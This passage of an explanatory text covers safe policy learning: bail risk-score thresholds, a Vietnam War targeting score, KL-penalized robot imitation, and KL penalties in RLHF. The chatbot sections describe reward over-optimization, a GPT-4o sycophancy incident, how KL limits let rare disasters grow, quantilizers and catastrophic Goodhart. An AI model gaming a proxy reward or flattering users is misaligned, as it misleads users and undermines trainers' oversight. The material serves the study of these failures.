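4. Choose the candidate with the best worst-case score. The existing rule is always a candidate, and its own score needs no extrapolation.

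In an invented example, 10% of people with 3 points, who have no flag, commit a violent crime before trial. With a flag, the rate is 12% among people with 4 points and 14% among people with 5, the highest total. A flag counts as 1 unit of harm and a violent crime as 10. Keeping the flag therefore results in an average harm of 10 × 0.12 + 1 = 2.2 units per person with 4 points, and 2.4 per person with 5.

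Nobody knows what the crime rate would be without a flag at 4 or 5 points. If it rises by at most 5 percentage points with each extra point, it would be at most 15% at 4 points and 20% at 5. The table repeats the calculation under looser assumptions.

| Largest rise per point | Worst-case cost without a flag, 4 points | Worst-case cost without a flag, 5 points | Chosen rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percentage points | 1.5 | 2.0 | No flags |
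| 8 percentage points | 1.8 | 2.6 | Flag at 5 points |
| 15 percentage points | 2.5 | 4.0 | Flag at 4 points, as before |

Every row uses the same observed crime rates, and only the assumption changes. Once it is loose enough, the method returns to the existing rule. Sampling error has the same effect. If the 10% came from so few people that the true rate might be 18%, even the tightest assumption would allow a rate of 23% at 4 points. The cost would then be 2.3, and the flag would stay.

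If the true outcomes lie within the bounds, and the records are unlimited, the chosen rule is never worse than the existing one. With n cases, Ben-Michael and colleagues proved that the new rule falls short by at most

6C(K − 1) · [ R + 2 · √( ln((K − 1)/δ) / n ) ]

with probability at least 1 − α − δ. K is the number of possible recommendations, C is the largest utility at stake in one case, and R measures how easily the candidate rules can fit noise. α is the chance that sampling error exceeds the margin in the first step, and δ is a further allowance for error. With 1,891 cases, two recommendations, a violent crime costing 8 flags and δ at 5%, the second term alone contributes about 3.8 per person. Flagging every arrestee would cost only 1. As with the offline methods, the formal promise is much too loose to be useful at this sample size.

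*A Hierarchy of Policy Learning Problems* (2026) notes that finding an improvement takes less data than finding the best rule, because an improvement doesn't have to be right about people for whom the choice hardly matters. In the simulation, the worst-case method improved on the existing rule on average in every setting. But the gap between it and the best rule never closed as the data grew, because new records under the old rule never show the missing outcomes.

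### What changed in Dane County

For the real analysis, Ben-Michael and colleagues applied the bounds to the effect of showing the judge the PSA, since effects often vary less than crime rates. They took the largest difference in estimated effect between neighboring point totals and multiplied it by a safety factor between 1 and 10. The largest difference was 1.6 percentage points among people without flags and 43.3 among people with them. The second figure is so large that the data provide almost no information about adding flags below 4 points. The data could therefore support removing flags, but hardly ever adding them.

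At 80% confidence, the method raised the threshold from 4 points to at least 6 whenever a violent crime was counted as up to 7 times as bad as a flag, even with the largest safety factor. A threshold of 6 would remove 95% of the flags. Among people with 5 points, showing the PSA had increased cash bail decisions by more than 30 percentage points without a meaningful drop in violent crime. At higher ratios, the result depended on the safety factor. With a factor of 3, the method kept the threshold at 4 once the ratio reached 13.

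The researchers also tried changing the points behind the flag. At intermediate costs, the method gave less weight to violent charges and earlier violent convictions. This result assumes the effects of the risk factors add up, and a statistical test gave some evidence against this assumption for people with flags. When the researchers allowed pairs of factors to interact, they found no safe change for any cost above 1.

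The scores for missing court and for new crime did not change. Each has six levels, and the researchers would have needed to see all six at each value of a risk factor to separate their effects. The table that combines the two scores into a bail recommendation did not change either. Some of its recommendations arise from only one combination of scores, and in the region where the data could in principle identify an effect, only three people with a new-crime score of 3 had been recommended cash bail.

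### How the choice of costs preserves the rule

In the worst-case comparison, removing a flag is worthwhile only if the cost of a violent crime, multiplied by the largest possible rise in the crime rate, is less than the cost of the flag. In the invented example with the tightest assumption, the crime rate at 4 points could rise by at most 3 percentage points. The flag is therefore removed if the cost of a violent crime is 10, which gives a product of 0.3, but kept if that cost is 50, which gives 1.5.

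Giving violent crime more weight mostly restores the existing rule rather than producing a stricter one, because it makes the uncertainty count for more, whether or not flags prevent any crime. An official who sets the weight high enough can therefore keep the existing rule without any evidence that it works.

Ben-Michael and colleagues declined to set the ratio of the harm of an assault to the harm of a flag. They said it depends on social preferences, and that officials and the affected communities may need to settle it together. As a rough guide, they cite a survey in which half of respondents rated being assaulted as bad as spending between five days and six months in detention. If a flag were as bad as a month in detention, the ratio would lie between 1/6 and 6, low enough to change the rule. But a flag is only advice and is less harmful than a month in detention, so the right ratio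 may be higher.

A flag harms a defendant mainly by making cash bail more likely, so it is more realistic to count the judge's cash bail decisions as the harm than the flags themselves. When the researchers did this, they found no safe change at any confidence level above zero, and the existing rule stayed in place. The method also has to assume the worst about how a different recommendation would affect the judge, because that effect is unobserved.

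### No worse than what?

As in the clinic, the guarantee is only as good as the existing rule, and the PSA made little difference in the trial. In the final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024) found that 28% of people committed a new crime when the judge had the PSA, and 27% when the judge did not. They found no significant effect on violent crime, missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness. Their best guesses were that the PSA classified risk poorly in Dane County and that bail rarely deterred anyone, since they estimated it could change the behavior of only about 5% of arrestees.

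Other evidence also suggests that the existing scores set a low bar. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael and Greiner, 2024) found that the recommendations did not make the judge's bail decisions more accurate, and that replacing the judge with the score made them less accurate. *Man and machine* (Dyevre, 2026) reviewed the wider research and concluded that such tools have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

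The comparison also takes the existing rule's treatment of defendants as its baseline. Dane County became interested in risk scores partly out of concern about racial disparities, but the guarantee covers only an average of violent crimes and flags across all arrestees. A new rule could preserve every disparity, or make one group worse off, and still satisfy the guarantee.

The definition of harm also matters. A risk score predicts what will happen if nobody intervenes, but not what will happen if somebody does. Two people can be equally likely to commit a crime if released, even though bail would stop only one of them. In *Triage Score*, Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) proposed scores that account for both outcomes. On data from their own pretrial trial, these scores gave substantively different results about which rules were better.

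Ben-Michael and colleagues accept much of this. They write that their notion of safety reflects the view of whoever sets the costs and offers no guarantee to people with different priorities. They also stress that failing to find strong evidence for a change does not mean the existing rule is desirable. This describes the method fairly, but in practice a county that requires proof before any change will keep recommending cash bail in cases where nobody has shown that it helps.

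### A wartime score and a different definition of safety

Jia, Ben-Michael and Imai (2025) addressed two of these weaknesses, the reliance on an average and the focus on the worst case, in *Bayesian safe policy learning with chance constrained optimization*. They studied the Hamlet Evaluation System, which the US military used to rate the security of regions during the Vietnam War. The system used fixed tables to combine 169 indicators into a score from 1 to 5, and regions with low scores got higher priority for air strikes. In the last quarter of 1969, commanders targeted 1,024 of 1,954 regions. Jia and colleagues asked whether data available at the time could have improved the tables.

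Their method limits the share of the population in groups that a new rule makes worse off. Suppose one candidate rule gives half the population a gain of 4 and the other half a loss of 2, while another gives everyone a gain of 1. Both have an average gain of 1, so a guarantee about averages applies equally to both. The limit can rule out the first because it makes half the population worse off.

The method also uses probabilities instead of the worst case. It starts from a prior, an assumption about which outcomes are plausible, updates it with the data and looks for the highest expected benefit within the limit. It can still forgo large gains. In an example from Jia and colleagues, changing one group's treatment has an expected benefit of 10 but about a 16% chance of harm, while changing another group's has an expected benefit of 1 and almost no chance of harm. If the groups are the same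 size and the average chance of harm may not exceed 5%, only the second group's treatment changes.

The new tables rated most regions as more secure and gave less weight to military factors, even when the goal was regional safety. An earlier study had found that the air strikes increased insurgent activity, so the old score probably steered commanders toward counterproductive strikes. Deferring to the old score would have preserved that error. In Dane County, a similar degree of caution preserved a rule with little measurable effect.

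The prior now controls how far the method extrapolates, as the bounds did before. In simulations without overlap, the method extrapolated further and harmed more groups when the prior assumed smoother effects. Researchers also still had to choose how to define harm. Jia and colleagues measured security, the economy and civic life, and did not count air strikes as harmful in themselves. Deaths from a strike counted only if they affected one of those measures.

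### What randomizing the recommendation would add

Dane County could fill the gap by randomly removing the flag for some people with 4 or 5 points. The trial already withheld the entire PSA from the judge in half of the cases, so this would be a smaller intervention, and the judge would still have the case file. Ben-Michael and colleagues developed their method for settings where ethics or logistics rule out such variation. They note that when variation is possible, safety no longer conflicts with finding the best rule, and other methods make better use of the data.

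A finite amount of evidence would then be enough. In the invented example, a violent crime is treated as 10 times as bad as a flag, so removing a flag is worthwhile if it raises the rate of violent crime by less than 10 percentage points. If the true rate is 12% with or without a flag, a trial would need about 80 people in each group to rule out a rise of more than 10 points with 95% confidence. If a violent crime is treated as 50 times as bad, the threshold falls to 2 points and each group needs about 2,000 people. Officials would still have to choose how much weight to give a violent crime, but a high weight could then justify more flags if the trial showed that flags prevent violent crime.

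## Robot control: an imitated policy that is too certain away from its data

Dane County's rule is a published formula, so anyone can work out what it recommends for a new defendant. In robot control, the incumbent is often a human expert who has demonstrated a task a few dozen times, and nobody has written down what the expert would do in other situations. Engineers therefore train a neural network to imitate the demonstrations, a method called behavioral cloning, and use the network as the reference policy. This reference policy only approximates the behavior policy, which is the expert's. In a state the expert never visited, the network still produces an action, but the action is a guess.

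In *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022, first presented in 2021), Rudner, Lu and colleagues studied robots that learn by trial and error under a KL penalty toward a network trained to imitate experts. They found that the network often assigned almost no uncertainty to its predictions in states its training data did not cover, which made the penalty strongest there.

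One task was to open a door with a simulated five-fingered hand. The expert provided 25 demonstrations of 200 steps each, and the learner received a reward only when it completed the task. Random finger movements almost never open a door, so a learner without demonstrations has little to learn from.

### How the variance collapses

A robot's actions are continuous quantities such as joint movements, so its policy usually gives a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution over actions. For each state s, the network outputs a mean μ(s) and a standard deviation σ(s), whose square is the variance. Maximum likelihood training then makes the expert's recorded actions as probable as possible. For a single joint, it maximizes the average over the demonstrations of

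−ln σ(s) − (a − μ(s))² / 2σ(s)²

where a is the expert's action. The best σ equals the typical size of the network's error. If the network misses the expert's action by about 0.2, the best σ is 0.2, and if it misses by 0.01, the best σ is 0.01. The variance therefore shrinks as the imitation improves. In the demonstrated states this is correct, because a small variance there means that the expert acts consistently.

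But the average includes only demonstrated states, so a large variance anywhere else does not improve the result. The network uses the same parameters for every state, and the variance at an unvisited state is whatever those parameters produce. The formula does not determine whether the variance rises or falls away from the demonstrations, but in the experiments it fell. On the door task it was small along the demonstrations and close to zero away from them.

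The problem is that this variance describes how much the expert's actions vary, not how much data the network has. σ can be 0.01 both for a movement the expert always makes the same way and for a state nobody has demonstrated.

### What a disagreement costs

For two Gaussian policies, the KL divergence is

KL = ln(σ₀/σ) + (σ² + (μ − μ₀)²) / 2σ₀² − ½

where μ and σ belong to the learner and μ₀ and σ₀ to the reference. Suppose the two means are 0.5 apart and the learner's standard deviation is 0.2. If the reference's is also 0.2, the divergence is 0.29/0.08 − 0.5, or about 3 nats. If the reference's is 0.01, the middle term alone is 0.29/0.0002, or 1,450.

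| Reference's standard deviation | KL divergence, in nats | Pull toward the reference's mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 3.1 | 12.5 |
| 0.1 | 13.3 | 50 |
| 0.01 | 1,447 | 5,000 |

Even a learner with the same mean as the reference would incur a penalty of 197 nats when the reference's standard deviation is 0.01, because the learner's actions vary more. To avoid that penalty, it would have to stop exploring. The penalty applies at every step. With β at 0.1, a single step at 1,447 nats subtracts 145 units of reward, in a task where success might bring a reward of 1.

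The last column of the table shows (a − μ₀)/σ₀² for an action 0.5 from the reference's mean. The penalty contributes β times this ratio to the gradient, which determines how far and in which direction training changes the policy. Halving the reference's standard deviation quadruples this contribution. Rudner and colleagues proved that the gradient grows without limit as the reference's variance approaches zero. The penalty then outweighs the reward, and the updates become large and unstable.

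One repair is to set a minimum variance. A floor of 0.01 (a standard deviation of 0.1) cuts the penalty for the disagreement from 1,447 nats to 13. But that is still four times the penalty in a demonstrated state with a standard deviation of 0.2, and it still pulls the learner toward a guess. The floor doesn't make the variance larger in unfamiliar states than in familiar ones. A much higher floor would weaken the pull toward the guess, but it would also discard the expert's precision where the demonstrations are reliable.

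### Testing the variance separately

To test the effect of variance alone, Rudner and colleagues took a reference policy whose mean actions achieved 60% of the best possible performance on simulated walking tasks, kept those means fixed, and set the variance to 0.01, 0.005 or 0.001 in every state. As the variance fell, the KL divergence and the gradients grew sharply, and the learner's returns stalled or collapsed. Even smaller variances produced numbers too large for the computer to represent.

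This experiment shows that a small variance can ruin training even when the reference's actions are reasonable. The experiment used the same variance everywhere, so it doesn't show whether the variance also has to rise away from the data. Testing that required a reference with a better measure of its uncertainty.

They used a Gaussian process, a statistical model that keeps the demonstrations and predicts the action in a new state from the most similar demonstrated states. Suppose there is one noise-free demonstration, and its state has similarity k to the new state, between 0 and 1. If the variance without any data is 1, the variance in the new state is 1 − k². This is 0.02 at a similarity of 0.99, and 0.99 at a similarity of 0.1. Far from the demonstrations, the penalty for a disagreement of 0.5 is therefore only about 1.3 nats, so the learner can explore.

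On the door task, the researchers then compared several reference policies that shared the Gaussian process's mean actions and differed only in variance. The mean actions alone opened the door about 80% of the time. With the Gaussian process's variance, the learner reached a success rate of nearly 100%. With variances from neural networks, including two common methods for estimating uncertainty, it never got above about 20% and later deteriorated, even though it was penalized for departing from a policy that succeeds 80% of the time. A floor of about 0.01 on the variances from ordinary networks and ensembles did not prevent this.

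Other fixes also fell short. A training bonus for wider distributions still left more variance near the demonstrations than away from them. An ensemble, which combines the predictions of several networks, avoided the collapse in some regions but not others. A Laplace distribution makes distant actions less improbable. With a scale of 0.01, its pull is 100 instead of 5,000, but the hand still learned nothing useful.

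### Results with the Gaussian process

With the complete method, the hand opened the door in 90% of attempts after 100,000 steps of practice. AWAC, a leading method of the time that keeps the learner near the data only indirectly, needed four times as many steps and was less stable. On another hand task, turning a pen to a target position, the Gaussian process matched or beat every competitor. It also beat them on all three locomotion tasks, in which simulated bodies learned to move from 15 demonstrations of 1,000 steps each.

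On one of the locomotion tasks, a two-legged runner called HalfCheetah, ensembles of neural networks were competitive with the Gaussian process when they had all 15 demonstrations. The gap grew with only one demonstration, while the Gaussian process learned about as well from one as from 15. The main disadvantage of the Gaussian process is computing time. A round of training took 16 seconds instead of 12 with 1,000 recorded steps, and 47 seconds with 15,000.

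The Gaussian process reference constrains the robot's policy least where there is the least data, which seems to contradict baseline bootstrapping. Baseline bootstrapping copies the existing policy most strictly where records are few, but it needs to know that policy's action probabilities in every state. For the robot, the expert's behavior is unknown in states that weren't demonstrated, so a strict penalty there would enforce the network's guess about what the expert would do. A reference with high variance everywhere would rule out too little, but the Gaussian process has high variance only away from the demonstrations.

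But this also means the penalty gives almost no protection in unfamiliar states. All these experiments took place in simulation, where a bad action wastes only computing time. A physical hand making nearly random movements in an unfamiliar position could damage itself or the door.

### Later work on calibrated references

Palenicek, Vogt and colleagues (2026), in *XQCfD*, obtained similar behavior from a neural network, which avoids the growing amount of computation a Gaussian process needs. They passed the network's features through periodic functions with fixed random weights, so that away from the demonstrations its predictions return to a nearly even spread over all allowed actions. In six of the 11 simulated manipulation tasks they tested, training was clearly more stable with this reference policy than with an ordinary network.

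Removing the KL penalty made the learner lose its imitated skill completely in six of the 11 tasks. Palenicek and colleagues could not explain why it failed to relearn the skill with more practice. But where the cloned policy succeeded only 20–30% of the time, the full method had little advantage over a learner that used the demonstrations without a penalty. A stronger penalty also slowed improvement when the cloned policy was weak. Calibrated uncertainty removes false confidence in unvisited states, but it doesn't correct poor behavior in states the demonstrations cover.

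*Posterior Behavioral Cloning* (Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues, 2025) changes the imitation itself. Suppose a state has four possible actions and the expert chose the same one in all three visits. Ordinary cloning gives that action a probability of 100%. If every way of behaving was equally plausible beforehand, the best estimate of the expert's probability of choosing it is 4/7, or 57%, with 14% for each other action. After 300 identical choices, the estimate would be 99%. The method blends this estimate with ordinary cloning, and for continuous actions it adds noise in proportion to how much the members of an ensemble disagree.

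They tested the method on a real robot arm, using ten demonstrations of putting corn in a pot. After 100 practice attempts, the arm sampled actions from its imitated policy and chose among them by their estimated value. It succeeded in 13 of 20 trials, compared with 5 of 20 with ordinary cloning. This training used no KL penalty, but the arm still depended on the imitated policy because it could choose only from the actions that the policy proposed.

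### When certainty is not correctness

A reference policy can have low uncertainty about what the expert would do even where that action doesn't work. In *Accelerating Residual Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation*, Dodeja, Schmeckpeper and colleagues (2025) kept a pretrained policy's action wherever its uncertainty was below a threshold and added a learned correction elsewhere. They lowered the threshold to zero during training, so the correction eventually applied everywhere. When they kept the threshold constant, the learner could not improve on the pretrained policy's performance.

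The method assumes that the pretrained policy is right wherever it is certain. In two simulated kitchen tasks, the demonstrations included undirected play, so closeness to the data was a poor sign of the policy's competence. The method did not improve on the pretrained policy when it measured uncertainty by distance from the data, but it did when it used disagreement among an ensemble of policies.

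Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Based Smooth Policy Regularisation for Reinforcement Learning with Few Demonstrations*, instead considered uncertainty about which action is better. At each demonstrated state, an ensemble estimates the value of the expert's action and of the learner's current action. The weight on imitation is the estimated probability that the expert's action is better. If the estimates are 0.6 for the expert's action and 0.5 for the learner's, each with a standard deviation of 0.1, the weight is 76%. With a standard deviation of 0.02, it rises to almost 100%. If the learner's action has the higher value, the weight falls toward zero as the estimates become more certain, so the learner imitates a demonstrated mistake less.

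On a two-block stacking task, this version succeeded 84% of the time. A variant that also accounts for the size of the advantage reached 92%, while the best competing method reached 14%. The imitation term applies only at demonstrated states, so it can't push the policy toward guessed actions elsewhere.

### Robot policies without a usable variance

Many current robot policies use flow matching, which generates an action by refining random noise over a series of steps. These policies do not output a variance that a penalty could use. In *Coherent Moment Propagation*, Saavedra-Ruiz, Li and colleagues (2026) proved that one existing method's estimate of the policy's uncertainty also collapses toward zero as the number of refinement steps grows. In a small example with 100 steps, that method gave 1/46 of the correct value, while their corrected method came within 1%. They used the corrected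 estimates to detect failures and choose new demonstrations, not to weight a KL penalty.

In *Uncertainty-Gated Exploration Noise Suppresses Task Collapse in Online RL Fine-Tuning*, Yardımcı and Çoğurcu (2026) adjusted how much a flow-matching policy explores based on how novel a situation is and how uncertain its value is. Over three runs on seven tasks, no task fell below half its original success rate by their main measure. With a fixed amount of exploration, tasks fell below that level in two of three runs. But none of the methods improved on the original imitated policy, so the adjustment only preserved existing skills.

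*Beyond Imitation* (2026) instead drops the penalty and reports that a navigation robot performed better without it, probably because the robot could adapt to obstacle layouts that were rare in its original training data. The training still limited drift by restricting the size of each update and freezing the parts of the network that process images.

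## Chatbot training: a penalty for drifting from the original model

The simulated robots learned from a correct reward and an unreliable reference policy. In chatbot training, the reward is usually the less reliable of the two. The reference policy is a language model, and a computer can calculate exactly how likely it is to produce any given text. The reward only estimates what people want, and it is least reliable for text unlike the examples used to build it. This is the main reason developers penalize drift from the original model.

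### Turning comparisons into a reward

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used it to train language models to summarize Reddit posts. Paid labelers made about 65,000 comparisons, each time reading a post and choosing the better of two summaries. The researchers used these choices to train a reward model, a neural network that scores summaries. The difference between two summaries' scores predicts how likely a labeler is to choose one over the other. For example, a summary that scores 1 point higher than another has a predicted 73% chance of being chosen.

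Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model to increase the average of

r(x, y) − β · ln( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

where x is the post, y the summary and r the score. Averaged over the policy's own summaries, the logarithm is the KL divergence from the reference policy, a copy of the model made just before this step, after it had learned to imitate human-written summaries. Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for the penalty. It stops the policy from settling on a single kind of output, and it keeps the summaries similar to those in the reward model's training data.

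Labelers preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large that had only been trained to imitate people. But the reward model was biased toward longer summaries, so a policy could raise its score by writing longer ones. When labelers improved a summary with an edit that also shortened it, other people preferred the edited version 76% of the time, while the reward model scored it higher only 63% of the time.

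### Quality that rises and then falls

Stiennon and colleagues tested how far they could trust an early version of their reward model by training a series of policies with weaker and weaker penalties and having labelers judge the results. A little optimization improved the summaries. More optimization made them worse, although the reward model still scored them highly, and eventually its scores were negatively correlated with the labelers' preferences.

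Researchers call this over-optimization. Lambert's textbook chapter *Over Optimization* distinguishes it from overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples but badly on new ones. An over-optimized model scores higher even on new examples, but the score no longer matches what people want.

Because human judgments are expensive, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) replaced the labelers with a large "gold" reward model whose scores it treated as the truth. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses. Smaller reward models trained on these labels supplied the proxy reward, the score used in training. The researchers then increased the proxy reward through either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling and tracked the gold score. Best-of-n sampling draws n responses from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest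 proxy reward.

With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the change in gold score closely followed

d · (a − b·d) for best-of-n sampling, and

d · (a − b·ln d) for reinforcement learning,

where a and b depend on the reward model. If a is 1 and b is 0.2, to take invented values, the first curve peaks at 6.25 nats with a gain of 1.25. At 25 nats the gain is gone, and beyond that the policy is worse than the one it started from. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using data up to about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 10.

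Gold scores were higher and declined less when the reward model was larger or trained on more comparisons, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A larger policy started with a higher gold score, but its score peaked after almost the same amount of drift as a smaller one's.

Most of the reinforcement learning runs had no KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues added one, the proxy reward at a given distance from the reference policy rose, but the gold score stayed the same. The penalized policy moved along the same gold-score curve and stopped sooner, much as it would with early stopping. They warned that this result might depend on their training settings, and Lambert writes that a stronger penalty does reduce over-optimization at a given distance.

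If the penalty only acts like early stopping, it helps only when developers choose a β that stops the policy near the peak. Outside such experiments, they have no gold score to show where the peak is. They also can't copy a safe limit in nats from one method to another, because reinforcement learning drifted much further than best-of-n sampling for the same gain. The experiment also leaves out labeling mistakes, because it treated the gold model's labels as true by definition, while real labelers can misjudge what they want.

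### How much drift the data can support

The same rise and fall appears in newer methods that skip the reward model and train the policy directly on comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning formula to results from these methods, using GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score, and found a good fit.

By 2026 the KL penalty had outlasted most alternatives. In *Regularization*, another chapter of the textbook, Lambert notes that researchers often add some other restraint to stabilize an experiment and then drop it from the next version.

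A KL penalty with a fixed β ignores the amount of evidence, as the clinic showed. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the permitted drift should depend on the number of comparisons. In their model, each possible response has an independent true reward drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a limit of K nats, no method can raise the average true reward by more than

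σ · √( 2 · min( K, ln(1 + 2pM) ) )

where p is the fraction of responses that suit a given prompt. The M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the data give no reason to favor any of the others. Picking the best of m random draws from a bell curve gains at most about √(2 ln m) standard deviations, which is where the logarithm comes from.

The limit K should therefore grow with the logarithm of M. Doubling the number of comparisons justifies only about 0.7 nats of extra drift, and multiplying it by 500 justifies about 6.2. The data don't support drift beyond K. The theorem predicts a plateau past K rather than a decline, because it assumes a proxy reward that makes the best possible use of the comparisons, which real reward models don't do.

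Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on data with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, using 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gold score reached, and a curve in ln M explained 99.0%. The experiment therefore confirms that returns diminish steeply but barely distinguishes between the two formulas. The researchers have not yet tested the law with human labelers or with a policy trained by reinforcement learning.

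### What a KL limit allows

The penalty should protect more than average quality. Suppose one in a million responses from the reference policy is a disaster, such as working instructions for a weapon. A KL limit only loosely restricts how common such responses can become.

Sort all responses into disasters and everything else. Merging responses into groups can never increase a KL divergence, so if the disaster has probability q under the reference policy and p under the new one, a limit of K nats requires

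p · ln(p/q) + (1 − p) · ln( (1 − p)/(1 − q) ) ≤ K

A policy can reach this bound exactly by making disasters more likely and leaving the relative odds of all other responses alone. With q at one in a million, the highest possible values of p are:

| KL limit, in nats | Highest probability of the disaster |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.2% |
| 1 | 9.5% |
| 10 | 76% |
| 13.8 | 100% |

Even a limit of a tenth of a nat lets the disaster become about 12,000 times as likely. The KL divergence stays small because it counts only the logarithm of the increase, weighted by how often the new policy takes the action. One of Stiennon and colleagues' over-optimized policies had drifted 250 nats, far beyond the range of the table.

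These are worst cases. Training makes a disaster more likely only if the proxy reward for it is high, and a long, specific text may be far rarer than one in a million. But within these limits, preventing the disaster depends on the reward model, and the penalty exists because the reward model is unreliable.

The penalty is even smaller for amplifying faults that are already common. If a reference model flatters the user in 20% of its replies, raising that to 60% adds 0.38 nats of divergence. In April 2025, an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made the chatbot so flattering that it praised a user who reported feeling like both a god and a prophet. Lambert explains that comparisons that favor supportive answers over accurate ones can reinforce such flattery.

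The penalty in the training code may also differ from its mathematical definition. No program can sum over all possible responses, so training estimates the KL divergence from samples. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) compares four ways of doing this. Only subtracting the log ratio from the reward, as Stiennon and colleagues did, pushes the policy in the correct direction on average. When the same log ratio is put in the loss function, the quantity that training minimizes directly, its push averages zero, so it adds noise without keeping the policy close to the original model.

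A third version is part of GRPO, a popular algorithm for training reasoning models. By Shah and colleagues' formula, its average push for a single choice is the same as that of a KL divergence with the two policies swapped. The swapped divergence mainly penalizes dropping what the reference policy often does, and barely penalizes adding what it almost never does. If the probability of the one-in-a-million disaster rises to 50%, the penalty is 6.2 nats in the usual order and 0.7 nats in the swapped one. Training was stable with this version but collapsed with the fourth. In tests on math problems with 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, the correct version gave better results, including on subjects outside the training task.

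### Limiting the multiplier instead

The quantilizer, a different kind of limit, gives much stronger protection against rare disasters. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed it in a paper for a 2016 workshop. It ranks the reference policy's actions by proxy reward and picks at random from the top fraction q, weighting each action by its reference probability. The abstract, reprinted in MIRI's *New paper* (2015), gives the example of a program that must make money on the stock market, with no regard for whether it causes a crash.

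Sampling from the top 1% makes each action in that group 100 times as likely and drops the rest. In general, sampling from the top fraction q makes no action more than 1/q times as likely. The one-in-a-million disaster therefore has a probability of at most one in 10,000, even if it has the highest proxy reward. This quantilizer's KL divergence from the reference policy is ln 100, or about 4.6 nats. A KL limit of 4.6 nats would also allow a policy that causes the disaster 38% of the time.

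The same bound covers any harm that is never negative, because the average harm can't grow by more than a factor of 1/q. A commenter on *Explained simply quantilizers* singles out Taylor's optimality theorem as the important part of the work. It applies when designers have a policy they know to be safe and know nothing else about the possible harms. In the worst case, all the harm comes from the action whose probability the new policy has increased by the largest factor. The best response is to cap that factor and maximize proxy reward under the cap, which means sampling from the top fraction of actions.

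The protection depends on how safe the reference policy is. If 1% of its actions cause some harm, the top 1% by reward may all be harmful. According to *When to use quantilization*, the guarantee requires that the people who specify the reward not leave out mistakes they often make themselves, though they may forget some other failures. The guarantee also applies only to whole responses. Sampling each token from the top half of the model's options could double the probability of each token, making a particular 20-token text about a million times as likely.

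Best-of-n sampling has a similar property. It returns one of n responses from the reference policy, so it can make a disaster at most n times as likely. When n is 1,000, its KL divergence from the reference policy is 5.9 nats. A disaster that occurs once in a million responses under the reference policy would then occur at most once in 1,000, whereas a KL limit of 5.9 nats would allow it in 48% of responses. Gao and colleagues still found that best-of-n sampling over-optimizes. A cap on the multiplier limits rare disasters but does little about common weaknesses, such as padding, that the reward model overrates.

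### Reward errors with heavy tails

Whether a policy gains from exploiting rare responses depends on how large the errors in the proxy reward can get. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true quality and X is the error. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

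In a heavy-tailed distribution, the probability of exceeding a value falls more slowly than any exponential as the value grows, so enormous values are rare but not vanishingly rare. Financial returns are an example. In a light-tailed distribution, such as a bell curve, extreme values become rare much faster.

Suppose a policy shifts its responses so that a fraction 1/t of them score above t. These high scores raise the average by roughly 1 to 1.5 points, whatever t is. The table shows the policy's KL divergence from the original model, in nats, if the original probability of scoring above t was 1/t³ (a heavy tail) or e^−t (a light tail).

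| Score t | Share above t after the shift | Cost with a heavy tail | Cost with a light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.37 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.08 | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.013 | 0.99 |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.0017 | 1.00 |

With the light tail, the KL divergence approaches 1 nat and stays there. With the heavy tail, it falls toward zero because the policy needs fewer and fewer extreme responses, without each one adding too much divergence. Kwa and colleagues proved that for every heavy-tailed distribution, some policy has an arbitrarily high average proxy reward with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. Nearly all responses stay as they were, so if the high scores come from errors, the true quality does not improve. They call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart.

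Light tails alone limit how much proxy reward a given drift can produce. If the error is also independent of the true quality, training with the penalty raises true quality. The optimum multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(U/β), where U is the proxy reward and β is the penalty's weight. Since U is the sum of true quality V and error X, this factor equals exp(V/β) · exp(X/β). The first part raises true quality, and independence keeps the second part from affecting it. If V and X follow bell curves with variances of 1 and 4, true quality rises by 1/β and the error by 4/β. Four fifths of the improvement in score is then worthless, but true quality keeps rising as β shrinks.

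True quality fell in the experiments of Gao and colleagues, so at least one of these assumptions must have failed. Kwa and colleagues suspect that it was independence. They give an example in which true quality follows a bell curve and large errors occur only for responses of middling quality. The error is zero on average at every level of quality, so the reward model looks unbiased. But the highest scores all go to middling responses with large errors in their favor, so selecting for those scores doesn't improve quality.

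To check the tails, they scored 30,000 random token sequences with each of two open reward models, and 16,000 responses from a chat model with the larger one. The scores looked light-tailed, except that the larger model's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. They also ran an automated search for high-scoring text. The best result scored only 1.9 points above the chat model's average, and it was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require a divergence of 13.35 nats from the original model while raising the average score by about 0.02 points.

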